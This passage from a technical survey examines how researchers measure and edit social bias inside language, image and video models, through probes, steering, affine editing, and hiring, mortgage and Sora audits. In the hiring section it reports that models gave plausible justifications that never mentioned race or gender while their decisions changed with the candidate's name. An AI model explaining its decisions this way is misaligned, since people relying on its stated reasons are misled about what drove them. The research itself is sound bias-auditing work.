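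Ahsan and Wallace take the fact that only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race as a sign that the task was not trivial, but this depends on how the mentions were distributed. If a share *m* of Black patients' notes mentioned race and no White patients' notes did, a feature that responded only to these mentions would have an AUROC of 0.5 + *m*/2. With equal numbers of Black and White patients, *m* could be at most 8.6 percent, which would give an AUROC of 0.54. If only one patient in ten was Black, *m* could reach 43 percent, and explicit mentions alone could give an AUROC of 0.72.

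If cocaine appeared more often in the notes of this hospital's Black patients, the probe would be more likely to select a feature that responded to both "African American" and "cocaine", because that feature would predict race better than one that responded only to "African American". The two concepts do overlap in the model, but the probe might have selected a different feature with another hospital's notes.

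A feature that responds to Black people or to old age does not necessarily involve a stereotype. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to separate features that respond to stereotypes from those that respond only to social groups, using a multilingual version of BBQ. In a question about a grandfather and his grandson booking a cab, they kept the story the same and changed only the answer, from the stereotyped "grandfather" to "grandson". Comparing the two answers excludes features that respond equally to both, even those that are strongly active whenever a story mentions old people. For each social category, layer and part of the layer, they kept the three features whose responses differed most between the answers. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in English, Spanish, Dutch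 and Turkish.

This comparison removes features that respond to the shared story, but "grandfather" and "grandson" also differ in age, so a feature that means "old" would still pass. The results suggest that many features like this did pass. Of 139 selected Llama features with a public description, 123 matched the social category in which they were found, and typical themes were seniority, gendered pronouns and body weight. These themes mostly describe groups and their traits rather than stereotypes about them. A stricter comparison would also include stories in which the stereotype fits the younger person, and keep only features that follow the stereotype in both kinds of story.

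### The bottleneck layer of an image generator

Many diffusion models use a denoising network called a U-Net, which compresses the noisy image to a small grid and then expands it again. The activations at the narrowest point are called h-space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they form an 8 × 8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, or 81,920 in total. Earlier research found that adding the same list of numbers to these activations tends to have a similar effect across different images and denoising steps, such as changing a person's apparent gender.

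In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) find meaningful directions in h-space from text prompts, without training a classifier or inspecting images by hand. Because activations during ordinary denoising are noisy and change from step to step, they added a small module that lets the generator predict the finished image in one step, and saved the h-space activations from that step for each prompt. Subtracting the activations for "a photo portrait of a man" from those for "a photo portrait of a woman" gives a gender direction.

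To measure the default gender of a profession, SCALEX compares a neutral prompt with female and male versions of it:

Δ = *d*(*h*_female, *h*_neutral) − *d*(*h*_male, *h*_neutral)

Here *d* is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). A positive Δ means that "a doctor" is closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor". Zeng and colleagues averaged Δ over ten scenes for each of ten professions. They also used CLIP to label the gender of people in images from the neutral prompts.

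| Profession | SD 1.5: women in images | SD 1.5: Δ | SDXL: women in images | SDXL: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.0003 | 60% | 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 42% | 0.0088 | 33% | 0.0172 |
| Chef | 12% | 0.0138 | 3% | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25% | 0.0145 | 10% | 0.0398 |
| Farmer | 23% | 0.0153 | 10% | 0.0472 |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.0170 | 23% | 0.0371 |
| Police officer | 10% | 0.0295 | 7% | 0.0616 |
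| Engineer | 2% | 0.0394 | 7% | 0.0428 |
| Construction worker | 2% | 0.0428 | 0% | 0.0736 |
| Pilot | 2% | 0.0470 | 0% | 0.0917 |

Professions with a larger Δ generally had fewer women in their images. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.83 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.78 for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Δ is therefore useful for ranking professions but too imprecise to replace counting the women in the images. For example, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, "doctor" was closer to the male version than "chef" was, yet 45 percent of the doctors were women, compared with 12 percent of the chefs.

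A Δ of zero doesn't correspond to an even gender split. SDXL's Δ for teachers was slightly positive, although 60 percent of the teachers it generated were women. Zeng and colleagues interpret SDXL's larger Δ values as a sign of stronger bias, but distances in two networks may not be on the same scale. The image counts are better evidence for this claim. SDXL generated fewer women than the other model in eight of the ten professions.

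In Stable Diffusion 1.5, other ways of specifying gender produced similar results. The correlation with the original wording was 0.92 for "man" and "woman", 0.85 for first names and 0.72 for titles such as "Ms." In SDXL, the correlation was lower for names (0.62) and titles (0.50). Names and titles also suggest age and background, as they do in paired text prompts. Four of the 100 prompts meant to be neutral contain a gendered word, such as those describing a lawyer at "his" desk and a teacher with "her" students.

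The method can also rank descriptions that don't mention gender. Among prompts about hair, a bald head with a beard was closest to "man", and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was among the closest to "woman". Extraction takes about a second per description on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the method can cover hundreds of descriptions quickly. However, it depends on the bottleneck layer of a U-Net. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers, which have no equivalent layer, and Zeng and colleagues leave these models for future work.

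In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) claim to uncover bias "encoded in the latent space" of five image generators, but they audited only the generators' outputs and didn't measure any internal representation. They generated 100 images for each of ten professions with each generator, 5,000 in all, and nine people labelled the apparent gender and race of the person shown. The study is similar to audits that use neutral prompts to count who appears.

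The audit found very strong skews. Four of the five generators drew only women as caregivers and nurses, and the fifth did so almost always. Kandinsky 3.0 and Qwen-Image drew only men as chief executives, and 3 percent of FLUX.1's chief executives were women. The people Qwen-Image drew were 95 to 99 percent East Asian in every profession except politics, where 98 percent were White. Kandinsky drew mostly White people, but 75 percent of its caregivers were Black.

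The images can't show whether these patterns come from the text encoder, the denoising network or both. Sufian and colleagues attribute the skew largely to imbalanced training data, which they didn't examine. SCALEX provides some evidence of where such patterns arise in the older SDXL, because it finds a related one in the U-Net itself, but the text encoder could still be the original source.

### Control tasks, unseen prompts and missing cues

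A probe can be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random answers. Their main task was to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. The tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

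selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

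The same check works for social attributes. A researcher who trains a gender probe on 200 first names can assign each name to a random class and train a second probe on those classes. If the first probe is 95 percent accurate and the second 90 percent, the probes are mostly recognising individual names. The researcher can also test both probes on names absent from the training set, where accuracy on the random classes should fall to 50 percent, while a probe that reads gender should still do well.

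A control task can rule out memorisation, but not a surface cue that correlates with the label, such as the Russian language in the clinical notes. For social attributes, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore claims too much when it says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Testing on prompts from a different source is the better safeguard, because a cue that works in one hospital or one set of templates may fail elsewhere.

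Tumurchuluun and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish correct answers from stereotyped ones. At the best layer, these probes had average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.85 to 0.90. Control probes trained on random labels scored about 0.50, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But if the stereotyped answer in questions about age usually names the older person, a probe could succeed by recognising words for old people. Training it on questions about age and testing it on questions about disability would reduce this risk.

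A probe that finds nothing may simply have had too little to find. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, point out that researchers usually test probes on paired sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence reveals the group. Most ordinary sentences about a person don't. If a share *α* of sentences contains such a cue, and *s* measures how far apart the two groups' activations are, the highest possible AUROC in their model is

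*α*² Φ(*s*/√2) + 2*α*(1 − *α*) Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − *α*)²/2

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the groups are very far apart, both Φ terms are close to 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *α*)²/2. For the same language model, a probe that is perfect on paired sentences can then reach at most about 0.76 if 30 percent of sentences contain a cue, and 0.60 if 10 percent do.

Small samples add to the problem because, with 50 sentences per group, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so an AUROC of 0.55 could be due to chance. Hai and Li tested the formula on six open models and four types of bias, and it predicted the decline well. They recommend that an auditor with too few cues report that the test was underpowered rather than conclude that the model is unbiased.

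### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose a model stores an applicant's gender in one number, *g*, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the applicant's skill in another, *k*. A probe can read gender from *g* with 100 percent accuracy whether or not gender affects the model's decisions. If the model recommends everyone with *k* above 0.5, gender has no effect. If it recommends everyone for whom *k* + 0.2*g* is above 0.5, women need a skill above 0.7 and men only above 0.3.

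Models often need to represent a person's group, as Google's did to suggest a phrase in Spanish, so representing the group a name suggests is not itself bias. Hu and colleagues call representations of race "not inherently problematic" and locate bias in how a model uses them. Fuentes and Mueller use a lower threshold, counting it as bias if race or gender changes the model's internal estimate of competence. Such a change is more worrying than a representation of the group alone, because the estimate is supposed to depend only on ability. But people are treated differently only if the change affects the model's answers.

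A model can also give the wrong answer when a probe can read relevant information from its activations. Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess patients' race from clinical notes with only indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, even though the probe had found a direction in its activations that linked Russia with White patients.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared the layers where probes best detected stereotyped answers with the layers where activations most influenced the output. They estimated influence from gradients, which show how much a small change in each activation would alter the model's preference for the correct answer. The probes worked best in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat later in the other two models, while influence peaked at the last layer in all three, a gap of 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth. A late peak may be normal for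 any kind of information, because the last layer feeds directly into the answer. The same comparison on questions without stereotypes would show whether it is. Even so, the gap means that the layer with the most accurate probe can be a poor guide to where a change would alter the model's answers.

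## Experiments that change internal representations

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about a social group by altering that information inside the model while keeping the prompt the same. If changing the model's activations along a direction associated with race turns a mortgage approval into a denial, the decision can depend on that direction. A probe can't show this, because it reads activations without changing them.

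### Adding, removing and resetting a direction

Let *h* be an activation and *u* a group direction of length 1, found with a probe or by subtracting average activations. Adding the direction pushes the activation towards one group:

*h*′ = *h* + *αu*

The strength *α* sets the size of the push, and a negative *α* pushes towards the other group. Projection, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word embeddings, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction, (*h* · *u*)*u*. Affine editing instead sets that part to a fixed value *b*, usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

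*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose *u* = (0.6, 0.8), and that a loan application produces the activation (2, 1) with one name and (1.4, 0.2) with another. Their components along *u* are 2 and 1. Adding the direction with *α* = −1 turns the first activation into the second. Projection turns both into (0.8, −0.6), and affine editing with *b* = 1.5 turns both into (1.7, 0.6). After either edit, the rest of the model receives the same numbers for both names. But affine editing moves each activation by only 0.5, while projection moves them by 2 and 1, so affine editing is less likely to disturb other information. In a real model, either edit may leave other traces of the group, as Gonen and Goldberg found with word embeddings.

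If removing a direction from a model's internal representations closes a gap in its decisions, the model was probably relying on that direction. If adding the direction flips decisions, this shows only that the model can respond to it, not that it does so in ordinary use.

Removing a direction can also change a model's activations as intended but have little effect on its outputs. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) projected a gender direction out of the activations of language models that make recommendations. This made the activations less sensitive to gender, but the differences between the recommendations did not shrink to the same extent. A probe could detect gender from that direction, but the direction was evidently not the only source of the unequal recommendations.

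### Hiring decisions with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) begins with a hiring audit that used paired prompts. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés, varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results are averages over the four. With these plain prompts, the racial gap was about two percentage points or less in all four open models they tested.

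They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from the careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". The gaps between women and men were generally smaller and favoured women. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the sizes of the gaps are mostly of historical interest, but an auditor of any model could miss similar gaps by testing only the plain prompt.

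Meta's page contained language about diversity, which could have led the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted that language, and gaps of similar size remained. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision changed with the candidate's name on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender.

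One of these résumés described about 20 years of mostly military and government work. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, it counted the same background against the candidate and recommended rejection. This pair shows how easily a model can write a plausible justification for either decision, though one pair is not evidence of bias.

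### Resetting race and gender in the hiring models

Karvonen and Marks next applied affine editing to the four open models. They computed race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and credit. They divided each number in a direction by its usual spread so that a few very large activations would not dominate. They then reset the activations along both directions to their midpoints at every token in every layer.

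The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Because the directions came from different texts, the edit could not have worked by memorising features of the résumés. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group. Before the edit, models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in more than the race of their students, but race probably contributed to the gap, because a race direction derived from other prompts closed it.

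The table shows how the edit affected the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates they chose to interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
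| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher group's would raise the average for two groups of equal size by six points. This model's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must have made it more lenient towards both groups. An employer who used the edited model would also have to reset its hiring threshold. With the plain prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

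Simple projection, which sets a component of the activations to zero, worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Gemma 3's activations are unusually large, so setting the component to zero probably moved them much further from normal than setting it to the midpoint did.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning or fairness

Changing the prompt is much easier than editing activations, and is the only option for users of a closed service. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces gender bias in five open models. It used four sets of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always that the text gives too little information.

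The results were inconsistent. On BBQ, the instruction raised the share of correct answers from 64 to 95 percent in Mistral 7B and from 43 to 76 percent in Llama 3 8B. On a test of socioeconomic stereotypes, it lowered the share from 85 to 68 percent in QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason. In Qwen2.5 32B, it lowered the share from 78 to 69 percent on StereoSet, a test built from stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

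Pearman and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations. In most layers, the probes could predict whether a model would choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite or "unknown", with and without the instruction. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the models and that the improvement is superficial. The benchmark results support the view that reasoning is unreliable, but the probes add little support because a model's activations normally carry information about the answer it is about to choose, whether or not it reached that answer fairly.

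Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli (2025), in *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of asking models to avoid stereotypes. They gave models sentences with a blank and compared the probabilities of a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word and an unrelated one. To get probabilities for an early layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to that layer's activations.

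In sentences about race, the request lowered the stereotyped word's share of the final probability from 63 to 53 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63 to 51 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The stereotyped word was still the most likely of the three. In Gemma's second-to-last layer, its share fell only from 82.5 to 81.7 percent.

These figures probably understate the benefit to users, because a model can avoid all three words and write a harmless fourth. When Cassese and colleagues asked for lists of suitable words, human raters found stereotypes in 36 percent of Gemma's lists without the request and in 14 percent with it. For OLMo 2, the figure was 31 percent either way, even though the probability of the stereotyped word had fallen. Changes in internal probabilities therefore did not reliably predict what people noticed in the text.

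### Reducing stereotypes without losing recognition

Removing all information about gender from a model could make it worse at legitimate tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she" in a translation. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether an edit could reduce a model's stereotypes about jobs while leaving it able to recognise the group that a name suggests.

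They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of names or jobs and told it to attach a gender or race to each item. The names came with labels from a dataset, so the researchers could score the answers as right or wrong. A job has no correct gender or race, so they compared the model's answers with an even split. In another task, the model attached a level of education to each job, and the baseline was US labour statistics. They measured the skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

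KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*) / *R*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of the model's answers in category *c* and *R*(*c*) is the baseline share. If the model labels 90 percent of engineers as men and the baseline is 50 percent, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

Shan and Mueller then set 100 sparse features per layer to zero. They chose the features either by attribution (how strongly a feature affected the probability of the model's answer) or by correlation with the group label. The table gives the main results.

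| Features set to zero | Change in skew for jobs | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, chosen by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, chosen by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education, chosen by attribution | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Education, chosen by correlation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

The results for race suggest that recognising a group and stereotyping it are partly separate processes in this model. The paper's phrase "surgical debiasing" overstates the result, though, because most of the skew remained. If a two-way choice starts at 90 to 10, reducing the divergence by 6.1 percent leaves a split of about 89 to 11, and reducing it by 34.2 percent leaves about 83 to 17.

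The outcome also depended heavily on which features the researchers removed. Removing only the race features that both methods selected could increase the skew by more than 95 percent, and removing one set chosen by correlation reduced accuracy on names by 14.5 percent. Even removing the most successful set of race features reduced the skew for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. When the researchers removed the education features chosen by attribution, the model tended to answer "Bachelor's degree" whatever the job. An edit that reduces one stereotype therefore needs testing on other groups and on individual jobs.

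### Turning features up and down in image generators

Editing internal representations can also change the pictures a model generates. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on the bottleneck layer of two diffusion models, a version of Stable Diffusion and a model that generates faces without a prompt. A classifier estimated a person's gender, age or race from the activations, and the researchers used its gradients to find the features that most affected the estimate. They then multiplied each selected feature *s* by *β* or added *β* to it, and adjusted *β* to control the mix of people in the pictures.

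They measured how far the mix was from equal shares. With two genders, this distance is √2 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the share of one gender. The results for Stable Diffusion are averages over four occupations.

| Attribute | Face generator, before | Face generator, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.046 |
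| Age (3 groups) | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.558 | 0.401 |

For gender in Stable Diffusion, the change corresponds to going from a 90/10 split to about 53/47. A standard measure of image quality stayed about the same or improved. The edit was much less effective for race, where retraining the generator reduced the distance to 0.198 and an earlier editing method reduced it to 0.175. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method had trouble identifying some racial features and that strong edits lowered image quality.

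Shi and colleagues call the selected features "bias features", but many simply represent a person's appearance. Those they inspected included short hair, a moustache and a head turned to the side. Strengthening a moustache feature will naturally produce more men. They could also overshoot an even split, shifting a face generator from about three men for every seven women to seven men for every three women. The experiment shows that these features control apparent gender, but not that they caused the original skew, because an edit at the bottleneck could also compensate for a stereotype from the text encoder.

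A stricter test would be to record the features' values for the prompt "a person" and impose them while the generator produces images for "a doctor". If the doctors then had the same gender mix as the people generated for "a person", this would show that the features carry the stereotype about doctors.

### Mortgage decisions with nearly equal outcomes

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied a model whose decisions already looked fair, unlike the hiring models, which had a visible gap for an edit to remove. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of White Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. Gemma 3 12B had to answer "A" to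 approve or "B" to deny.

The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, a split that chance could easily produce. The model also approved more applications as credit scores rose, so it was using their contents.

For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average activation for White names from the average for Black names. They call the difference *μ* and added multiples of it to individual applications:

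*h*′ = *h* ± *αμ*

Unlike *u* in the equations above, *μ* does not have length 1. With *α* = 1, the push is as large as the average difference the names already make. Tripathy and Buckmann used values of *α* from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs.

| Original decision | Name | Push towards | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | White | Black names | Almost all, in layers 18 to 24 at *α* = 40 |
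| Approved | Black | White names | Few or none |
| Denied | White | Black names | Few or none |
| Denied | Black | White names | Few or none |

If the direction made approval less likely on the Black side and more likely on the White side, the pushes in the first and last rows would both flip decisions, but only those in the first row did. Tripathy and Buckmann take this asymmetry as a sign of a hidden bias that works in one direction. However, flips also depend on how close an application was to the threshold. About two thirds of the applications were denied, and some had such low credit scores that even a large push might not have been enough to get them approved. Comparing the change in the scores for "A" and "B", instead of counting flips, would show whether the push was weaker in one direction.

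The pattern also differed in other models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering mainly flipped decisions on applications with Black names, and the sensitive layers came later. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half in the sensitive layers, so the steered model no longer reliably answered the question. Before steering, all three models had made similar decisions for both groups.

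Tripathy and Buckmann also report that the length of *μ* grows from near zero to about 1,200 before falling to about 8 in the final layer, and they conclude that the model amplifies the racial difference. But most of the growth between layer 24 and layer 46, near the end, reflects larger activations in general, because *μ* was about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation at both layers.

They then tried to find sparse features that represented race. They compared feature activity for Black and White names at four layers, controlling for the financial details, but the features that differed most had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, may have been too small to separate it. The type of cue could also matter. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature related to race in older Gemma models, but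 their hospital notes sometimes contained the words "African American", while the mortgage applications indicated race only through names.

### A latent risk or an artefact of steering

On one reading, the mortgage model is a latent risk. It has learned to keep race out of its decisions, but the association remains, and an unusual prompt or further training could make race affect its decisions again. In support of this reading, Tripathy and Buckmann found that instructions that never mentioned race, or a small amount of additional training, could produce large gaps in approval. *Silenced Biases* (2026) similarly argues that safety training can hide a model's unfair preferences behind refusals.

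The other explanation is that steering created the effect by producing activations that no real application would produce. With *α* = 40 and *μ* at about 1 percent of a typical activation, steering adds a vector about 40 percent as large as the activation. Changing the name on matched applications shifts the activation by *μ* on average, so it roughly tests *α* = 1, and the approval rates there were almost identical. The flips at high strength show that the direction can affect a decision, but they are weak evidence that an applicant's name would do so at a bank.

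The instructions are better evidence of a practical risk, because ordinary text produced the activations. But some of them told the model to take names into account, so part of the gap may come from the model following a bad instruction. The additional training is less informative, because it explicitly rewarded the model for denying applicants with Black names. It shows that the model is easy to train to be biased, whether or not it was biased before.

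One control that can help researchers decide between the two readings is to steer with random directions of the same length as the original direction. If these flip as many decisions, the model is reacting to the size of the disturbance. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Beyond Bias Scores*, with questions about age from BBQ. Removing a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5 7B lowered the share of stereotyped answers from 51 to 43 percent, while a random direction had practically no effect.

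A placebo direction, computed from two sets of names from the same racial group, can test whether decisions flip because of race or because of any change of name. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the placebo flipped far fewer decisions than the racial direction. But the placebo directions were also much shorter, because differences between random names from one group largely cancel out in the average, so adding them at the same *α* changed the model's activations less. Length also confounds another of their experiments, in which they took *μ* from layer 46, added it at layer 24 and flipped every approval at *α* = 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry a strong racial signal, but the vector from layer 46 was also longer than layer 24's own. Rescaling all the directions to the same length would make both comparisons fair.

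Researchers also have to check that the edited model still does its job. Li and colleagues show that a bias score can improve because a model stops answering. For BBQ questions where "unknown" is correct, the score is

share answered × (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype. A model that answers 80 percent of these questions and follows the stereotype in 75 percent of its answers scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If it answers only 20 percent, with the same preference for the stereotype, the score falls to 0.10.

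When Li and colleagues edited Qwen2.5 7B in a setting they describe as a stress test, its bias score fell in all 11 categories of BBQ. But the edited model also switched to "unknown" on 20.8 percent of 1,500 questions whose text gave the answer. Its accuracy on such questions about religion fell from 48 to 8 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 31.8 percent. Across 99 combinations of model and settings, only 17 percent owed more than half of their apparent improvement to changes in how often the model answered. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edit reduced stereotyped preferences in all six categories tested, with little change in how often the model answered.

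The mortgage model had no "unknown" option, so the comparable check is whether a steered model still approves more applicants with high credit scores than with low ones. If it denies everyone, steering may have damaged its ability to assess credit instead of activating an association with race. The tester should also report the smallest amount of steering that changes a decision and compare it with the range that real names produce.

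The most convincing control is to find realistic text that has the same effect without steering. The hiring experiment did this with a company's careers page, which was enough to produce the gaps, and resetting the race direction then removed them. For mortgages, a tester could add a bank's actual lending guidelines and complete loan files to the matched applications, then look for a gap in approvals before changing any activations.

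## Video, picture stories and conversations

Videos, comics and conversations unfold over time, so they can contain kinds of bias that a single picture cannot. A person's apparent gender or ethnicity can change partway through a clip, and people can enter, leave and return. A stereotype can also lie in who acts, who speaks and who needs help, or in the order of events. Suppose a woman struggles with an engine until a man explains it to her. The story changes if he explains it first and she then finds the fault, even if each person's screen time stays the same.

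Researchers have mostly studied video by reducing each clip to one label or one embedding and then applying methods designed for pictures. These methods can measure who appears, but they discard most of the information about how a clip changes over time.

### Associations in Sora's videos

Much of the early work tested Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video generator. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, gave it 12 short prompts and made ten videos from each. All the nurses and secretaries were women, and all the muscular people were men. When the CEO prompt said that the person could be male or female, all ten videos still showed men.

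Sun and colleagues made 3,660 videos of five seconds each, in 122 sets of 30. For their Video Embedding Association Test, they took a frame every quarter of a second, computed CLIP embeddings for the 20 frames and averaged them into one embedding per video. They then applied the same formula as in association tests on words. The prompts for people specified a face on a grey background, so averaging the frames of these videos discarded little information about movement.

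In each row of the table, a positive effect size means videos of the first group were closer to pleasant videos than those of the second group were.

| First group | Second group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| White people | Black people | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| White men | Black men | 1.41 |
| Black women | White men | 1.35 |
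| Black women | White women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The racial gap was large among men and undetectable among women, so a test of race alone would give a misleading picture of both.

To validate the method, Sun and colleagues compared its scores with people's ratings of ten subjects and found a correlation of 0.91. Five of the subjects were very pleasant, such as a beach, and five very unpleasant, such as war, so any method that separates the two groups would get a high correlation, even if it ranked the subjects within each group badly.

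The effect sizes for 17 occupations also correlated with US labour statistics, at 0.93 for the share of men and 0.83 for the share of White workers. For seven academic prizes, the correlation with the share of winners who were not Black was 0.99. This last figure is less impressive than it looks because it depends almost entirely on the Nobel Peace Prize, where that share is 89 percent. For each of the other six prizes, it is at least 96 percent.

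Human judges agreed with the direction of the significant results for occupations and prizes, but effect sizes could be badly wrong, and a score of zero did not guarantee an even mix of men and women. The judges saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors, yet the original test gave doctors an effect size of −0.04, which suggests no association with either gender. Sun and colleagues suspect that work clothes affected the similarity scores. When they compared the doctors with videos of male and female doctors, instead of men and women in general, the effect size rose above 0.8.

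This uncertainty matters for their most surprising result. When they added a request for unbiased output that does not rely on stereotypes, the scores for jobs and prizes of every kind moved towards women and Black people. That brought the scores for jobs associated with men or White people closer to zero. But the scores for nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned towards women, moved further in that direction. The score for the Nobel Peace Prize went from −0.10 to −0.23 or −0.26, depending on the wording of the request.

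Sun and colleagues also count janitors and postal workers as cases that got worse, which is more debatable. Before the request, the five jobs they chose as associated with Black workers leaned slightly towards White people, with an average effect size of 0.27. After it, the effect sizes for janitors and postal workers crossed zero, to the side that leans towards Black people. About 18 percent of US janitors and 20 percent of postal workers are Black, so the change probably moved the videos away from labour statistics, but it may have moved them closer to equal shares. Counting the people in the new videos would test this better than checking which side of zero the effect size falls on.

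Outsiders can no longer repeat these tests on the same product. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company intended to bring it back. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the addition of synchronised dialogue and sound effects. A test of Sora's successors would therefore also have to cover sound, since averaged frames don't show who speaks or what they say.

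### Gender and ethnicity before and after preference tuning

Developers often improve a video generator by preference tuning. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of pictures, then train the generator to produce videos that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer pictures of one group, this training could change who appears in the videos.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tested this with their VideoBiasEval framework. They wrote prompts for 42 verbs, such as "bake", "kneel" and "shout". One version of each prompt described only "a person", and seven others named an ethnic group. Each generator made ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, labelled gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. The researchers took a majority vote over the frames to get each model's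 label for the video, then combined the three models' labels. In a check on 400 videos, these labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

The gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. A score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. The ethnicity score is a group's share of the videos minus its share under perfect equality:

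score = *P* − 1/*k*

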